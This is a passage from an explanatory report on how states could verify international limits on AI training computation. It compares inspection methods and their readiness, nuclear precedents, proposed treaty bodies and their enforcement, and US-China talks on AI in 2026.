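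Both sides would have to trust that checking cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes combining it with monitoring equipment in ordinary data centres. This purpose-built equipment would collect evidence where the chips are. A separate data centre, which both states had inspected, would analyse the evidence without revealing it. The scheme assumes difficult conditions, including that states can split training among small sites with almost no loss and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

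Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different result. The operator would have to log the type of chip, the software versions and how it grouped the data. *A system overview* reports reproducing a model's output exactly with this method, but only for a small model answering prompts, which is a much easier test than training across thousands of chips.

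A faulty chip or a bug in the checking software might cause a check to fail, and a state caught cheating would probably blame one of these. If inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement. The draft therefore calls for both sides to measure normal error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

### Does the declared run obey the limit?

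Once inspectors have confirmed a run, adding up its FLOP is fairly simple, but deciding which computation to count is harder. Ansari lists ways to improve a model without any single run exceeding the limit. A developer can train an existing model further, transfer abilities from a larger one, or give a finished model more computing time for each answer. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared sets a separate, lower limit for further training. A rule could also count the computation used for every earlier model that contributed to a new one, but inspectors would then need the new model's whole history.

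An agreement might also require safety tests before a developer releases a model. Inspectors would then have to show that the model they tested is the one the developer later runs. They could compare a hash of the tested file with one from the file in use. This would not show whether the tests were any good, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

### Six layers of checking

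Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. They argue that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that several together would cover each other's weak points.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Make the chip log its own activity | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that other states distrust |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
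| Power meters and similar sensors | Estimate total chip use, while reruns test the declared part | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a trusted checking cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | Fails if the few people involved are loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Fails if people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

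The layers are not fully independent, because the network taps and the sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse what they collect. A flaw in that cluster could undermine both.

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom might talk, and a state can't easily replace them all with loyal officials. It is unclear how well this would work against a determined government. Interviews would also give inspectors a power that IAEA safeguards agreements do not explicitly include.

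### What is ready in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that those most needed for an international treaty are the least developed. The table combines these ratings with the other studies' findings on individual devices.

| Status | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site visits, chip counts and cameras; rough power readings; satellite searches for large sites; programs that recognise training when the operator cooperates; interviews and whistleblower programmes |
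| Prototypes and early tests | Software that checks a chip's location; filters that remove hidden signals from network traffic; erasing a cluster's memory to show that no secret job is in it |
| Designed but not built | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters in chips; the complete traffic-recording device; a data centre that rival states both trust; a system for proving what happened in a large training run |

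The methods in the table differ widely in how long they would take to develop. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, but equipment that can resist a hostile intelligence agency would take much more work. FLOP counters in chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough data centres had the new chips. The main advantage of taps and sensors is that they could be fitted to chips already in use.

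Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but predict that they could after five years of serious effort, which governments have yet to fund. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

The disagreement is partly about what the rule lets data centres keep doing. Inspectors can already check that a data centre is switched off, because it draws almost no power and its chips are cold. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The sample rule is harder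 to check because it bans one very large job while letting the same chips go on serving customers. Most of the unfinished technology is for distinguishing the banned job from the permitted work.

### Where nuclear methods stop working

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The paper discusses three in detail and rates a public database of news, patents, research papers and shipping records as the most feasible. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent, though it would contain only what people had published.

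Voluntary reports by AI companies come next. Krawec gives the lowest rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, even though this is the closest equivalent of a nuclear operator's accounts. Counting chips is technically easy, but no international body has the power to demand an inventory.

Other differences are physical. Uranium gives off radiation and leaves traces that a cotton cloth can pick up years later, but a finished training run leaves nothing similar on the chips, and its operator can delete the logs. Inspectors may still find uranium that is missing from a store, but they can't go back and measure chip-hours they didn't record. If inspectors making a challenge inspection took several days to get through the gate, the operator would have ample time to stop a forbidden job and copy the model elsewhere. Inspectors therefore need continuous records more than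 they need surprise visits.

Enriched uranium also has few uses, whereas an AI chip can run hospital software and a prohibited job on the same day. The IAEA can draw conclusions from how much material a state has and how pure it is, but AI inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing.

The most discouraging lesson from nuclear arms control concerns the inspectors' own equipment. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemistry of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope.

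The draft and Cankaya's team therefore avoid relying on any one chip. Each side would use its own processors and compare the results. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones, such as glass splitters, which copy the light in a cable and contain no electronics. Nuclear researchers built instruments that measure a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether it passed. An AI checking cluster could limit its answers in the same way.

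### Protecting the model from the inspectors

A trained model is a file, so anyone who copied the one from the example would get the result of 100,000 chips working for 116 days, without needing the chips. Data centres also hold training methods and customers' private messages. An inspector at a missile base could count covered warheads without learning how to build one, but someone who reruns part of a training run needs the model, the code and the data.

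*A system overview* proposes keeping all of this inside the operator's building. Three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would run the same check with no outside connection. Their answer would leave the room only if all three agreed, and both sides would see exactly what left. A rigged cluster could still leak one bit each time by forcing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to limit how many disagreements they accept. The operator also has to choose between a checking room in every data centre, which means more rooms to guard, and a few shared ones, which means moving its secrets out of the building.

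Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace these rooms. They let an operator show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. These proofs are still slow. In one demonstration, a single chip needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed about 2,000 short pieces of text once. That is far too slow for checking everything but might be fast enough for checking random samples.

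War on the Rocks argues that better technology will not remove the conflict between checking and secrecy. Each added check can expose something valuable, and each protection leaves the other side with some doubt about compliance. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence would help inspectors catch more violations, but also let them infer more than the host meant to show.

### What FLOP does not measure

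Lawmakers already use FLOP as a rough sign of risk. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But the computation used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that at first covers only a few exceptional models can soon cover many ordinary ones.

Total FLOP is also a poor guide to what a model can do or what people use it for. *A system overview* goes further than most of the other studies and argues that it would not be enough to check the rules that matter, such as a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns. Its design would let inspectors sample individual pieces of work, which would be more informative but would also mean examining customers' data. Baker and colleagues separate whether a run stayed below a limit, which inspectors can establish, from whether the limit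 makes the world safer, which someone else has to show.

Better methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computation. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Nobody could find every cluster of that size. Scher therefore wants to restrict some AI research as well as chips, and lists 28 ways to support or check such restrictions, many of which would involve watching researchers instead of machines. They include code reviews, search warrants and auditors stationed inside AI companies.

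A limit on computation would still slow this research down, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and developers need big clusters to find out which ones still work. But as developers accumulated ideas that work at scale, states would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities. A cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need more than three years to exceed a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a few days to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

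## Who would inspect AI training, who would pay, and what states would have to accept

Researchers have designed several bodies that could inspect AI training, but no government has adopted one. The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with fifteen articles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual path to an international agency that would audit data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, propose a treaty organisation that would rely mainly on remote monitoring.

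| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors | The United States and China, alongside a joint technical body | An international agency | A new treaty organisation |
| Who pays | Members of the governing council, at first only the United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who hosts them | Data centres, permanently | The largest data centres, during audits | Data centres, during routine visits and after suspicious readings |
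| What they may order | Changes to a training run, a halt to it, or chips switched off | Not specified | Not specified |
| What follows a refusal | No permission to train, or chips switched off; then sanctions and possibly military strikes | No more imports of advanced chips | Not specified |

### A treaty run by two countries

Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. Their proposed treaty would halt its development, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI systems. Unauthorised training above the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

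Under Article III, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. They would also pay the regular budget, in shares they agreed on with each other. Other countries, such as France, would owe nothing but have no vote. The drafters argue that a small council could act quickly and would realistically reflect who leads in AI. Other powerful states could join it later.

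The budget rule does not specify who would pay the American and Chinese inspectors, though their own governments presumably would, as governments did for missile inspectors. It also does not settle whether a data centre could charge for escorts, cameras and lost computing time.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, so the limit would start below the state of the art. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would report the plan beforehand and let the technical body see all the code and training data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes without giving a reason, so either country could stop a medium-sized run in California, Shanghai or Paris.

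Article V covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would have to register these clusters and bring them into declared sites. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it and use it remotely. The state would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay in the register until officials certified their destruction.

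Sixteen H100s would need about two years to exceed the limit. That is half the earlier estimate, because the drafters assume a faster and less precise number format. Missing a single cluster of that size would therefore do little harm. Finding them all would be harder. The drafters' own timetable for the round-up doesn't reach clusters of 16 chips until the second year, long after the 120 days Article V allows.

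Article VII requires continuous checks at every declared cluster, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work. If the technical body decided that these checks could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. By contrast, when the IAEA loses track of uranium, it can only report the gap. Since most of the technology for telling a banned run from permitted work is unfinished, a strict technical body might have to close many data centres.

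The same article lets the technical body check sensitive sites, such as military ones, with more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. The drafters admit that other states may find this unfair. The arrangement would also make these sites an obvious place for a government to cheat.

Articles VIII and IX also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, states would have to lower the 16-chip threshold to less than one chip within three years (16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6). American and Chinese officials could therefore interview researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present, and place auditors inside some organisations.

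### When a state says no

Any member could request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the council called for one, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, much sooner than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Until the site opened, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it.

The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled their article on the chemical convention but dropped the voting rule that makes its inspections hard to block. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. In practice, the two powers would have to monitor each other through the permanent checks at declared sites and their own intelligence.

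An accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. It would again decide by consensus, which protects its own members.

Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without a vote. These include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, and could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

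The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But those strikes also ended inspections of the bombed plants, and the IAEA lost track of the uranium. The drafters also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but UN inspectors left just beforehand and did not return for almost four years. Strikes on data centres could leave nobody sure how many chips had survived or where their owners had taken them. The threat of force might still deter a state from refusing inspectors. But if someone attacked a country with its own missiles, inspections would probably end, and a promise by other members not to retaliate would be worth little.

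### A slower path through the chip trade

Belfield's proposal starts with existing government AI safety institutes, which test new models and would first share their results and methods. Governments would then agree on common standards at international summits, and a new International AI Agency would check whether companies followed them, mostly using published documents and remote monitoring. On-site inspections would come last. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring features.

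None of this could happen quickly. Belfield points out that the IAEA existed for thirteen years before it had a standard inspection agreement. The AI agency would also help its members use AI, as the IAEA helps countries use nuclear power, so members would gain benefits as well as obligations.

The agency could not punish a state that turned inspectors away, but its members would. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, they would stop exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. New generations of chips arrive so fast that a state could not rely on a stockpile for long. Only a few chip-making countries would need to take part, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state that refused inspections would lose its future supplies but could keep running its existing chips, a much milder penalty than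 the one in the MIRI draft.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fear of Chinese spying. This group would be easier to form, but it could not inspect the country its members worry about most. It would also lose leverage over outsiders as China improved its own chips. Belfield replies that the export controls cut off China's access anyway, and that the scheme would at least let China regain it by accepting checks.

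Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, but theirs begins with China. The two governments would issue a joint declaration and open secure channels between officials. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. They would wait until after that to negotiate limits and test ways to check them.

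### What the Uppsala counts can support

Andersson Sundén and colleagues based their design on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. An international body supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of the multilateral cases and 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either multilateral or bilateral, the percentages correspond to 18 of 38 and 3 of 61.

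A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that states tend to create or borrow an inspectorate when many of them are party to an agreement. But the 99 mechanisms were not all decided independently, since one treaty can contain several and negotiators copy clauses from earlier treaties. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no international inspectors, so states can manage without them, as they do in Antarctica. The counts also do not show which mechanisms detected violations, and a list of treaties leaves out failed proposals such as the biological weapons protocol.

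Another result looks less secure because it may depend on which treaties and clauses the database counts. In the database, all ten promises not to interfere with another country's satellites and sensors and all seven bans on deliberate concealment come from bilateral treaties. But Scher and colleagues, whose own draft includes both kinds of clause, find similar wording in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so its findings are best treated as preliminary.

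The Uppsala group also found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Their proposed organisation would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the biggest sites routinely and others when the data looked wrong or a member asked. An unusual reading could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. This is the most original part of the design, and it addresses a failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no member has ever been willing to demand a challenge inspection.

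An automatic trigger would have to be very accurate. If the organisation monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, it would launch 120 needless challenge inspections a year, and governments would soon stop taking them seriously. A state could also avoid the trigger by withholding its own electricity records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work. They do not say who would fund the organisation or what would happen if a government turned inspectors away.

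### Finding the inspectors

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Two hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's whole budget for 2026. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn an AI body against copying this rule because it drives out experienced staff.

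Counting chips, checking seals and guarding a door are ordinary jobs that don't require leading engineers, and a few specialists could supervise the reruns. But those specialists would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Most of the people able to judge a company's training code would therefore have worked for that company or a competitor and might want to go back, so a state could reasonably object to them as inspectors.

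A ban on advanced training would ease the shortage, since many of these researchers would lose their jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, is a partial precedent. If states only capped training at a high level, companies would keep hiring and the inspectorate would have to compete with them.

Methods for inspecting AI would also become outdated faster than those for inspecting chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures have changed little since 1997, while the Uppsala group expects AI abilities to change substantially every six to 24 months. Staff would need retraining throughout their careers, and states would have to keep approving new equipment in their data centres.

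### Objections

Smaller states could object that the MIRI draft treaty takes away too much of their sovereignty. The United States and China could amend it without anyone else's agreement. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. It could still face military action afterwards. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that only members would be allowed to own large clusters. This gives governments a reason to sign but leaves them little freedom to refuse.

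The larger powers worry more about espionage. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and requires a log of who has seen what. But the technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training, and Article X obliges it to give Washington and Beijing everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered. Under Article XIII, no member may gain access to models it did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. Belfield's limited rack inspections would expose much less, but they would also reveal less about what the chips had been doing.

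Many Americans would also ask why their country should give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would end that lead, but think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls. Inspections exist because states distrust each other, so bad faith is not a decisive argument against them. It matters more where inspectors can see little, as with a small team doing secret research. It also matters while the checking equipment is unfinished, because a state that stopped first would be relying on the other's word.

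The MIRI proposal concedes that governments could misuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argues that the present course is worse because a superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controls it, perhaps as few as one to ten people. This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Anyone who doubts that would see the treaty as a lot of surveillance with very little benefit.

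That doubt is the hardest objection to answer with inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. They cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers to assume that AI would come to outperform humans at everything. On that assumption, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, but most put it lower. A government might still want some protection against a smaller risk, but the smaller the risk, the harder it is to defend permanent foreign inspectors and the threat of air strikes. Belfield handles the disagreement better by starting with tests of actual models, so that states could add intrusive checks if the results justified them.

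### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at all three of their summits in 2026, but they have announced no agreement on inspections. The May meeting in Beijing led to plans for official talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit before Washington issued a matching statement. The paper lists access and verification among the issues that could cause trouble.

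Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to open a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it did. Such a channel lets one government ask the other about an accident but gives it no way to check the answer.

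The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to China's account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Neither commitment, as reported, gives inspectors access to anything. The military promise would also be very hard to check, because the evidence would be in secret orders and software.

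Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule begins to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The United States still has no treaty right to check in other countries whether companies obey the rule. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

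Experts disagree about how much to ask of the talks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest and pragmatic. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI abilities and to start preparing ways to verify them. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

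On 24 November, twelve authors, including American and Chinese scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how governments could turn broad aims into specific claims that the other side can check, and divide the possible methods into those based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust. They call for more testing and for work with public authorities and industry, and do not claim that the methods are ready. The paper commits neither government to anything. It is valuable because experts from both countries worked through the problem together, as scientists would have to do before any inspection could begin.

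In July 2025, China also proposed an international body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. As proposed, it would help countries share technology and coordinate their rules, but would not send inspectors into members' data centres.

### Who can already look inside an AI company

No state has a right to inspect AI training in another state. Existing access comes either from the companies themselves or from the laws of the markets where they sell.

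The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators might see more of a training run than any foreign inspector would, but they need the company's invitation and have no duty to report to another government.

Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord under which each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible committee on its board. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. It gives China no access to American companies, and no Chinese company signed it.

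The European Union's powers are stronger. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers on American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU without their governments' consent. But a company can avoid them by staying out of the European market, and the Commission cannot send its staff into a data centre in Texas or Shanghai without permission from the government there.
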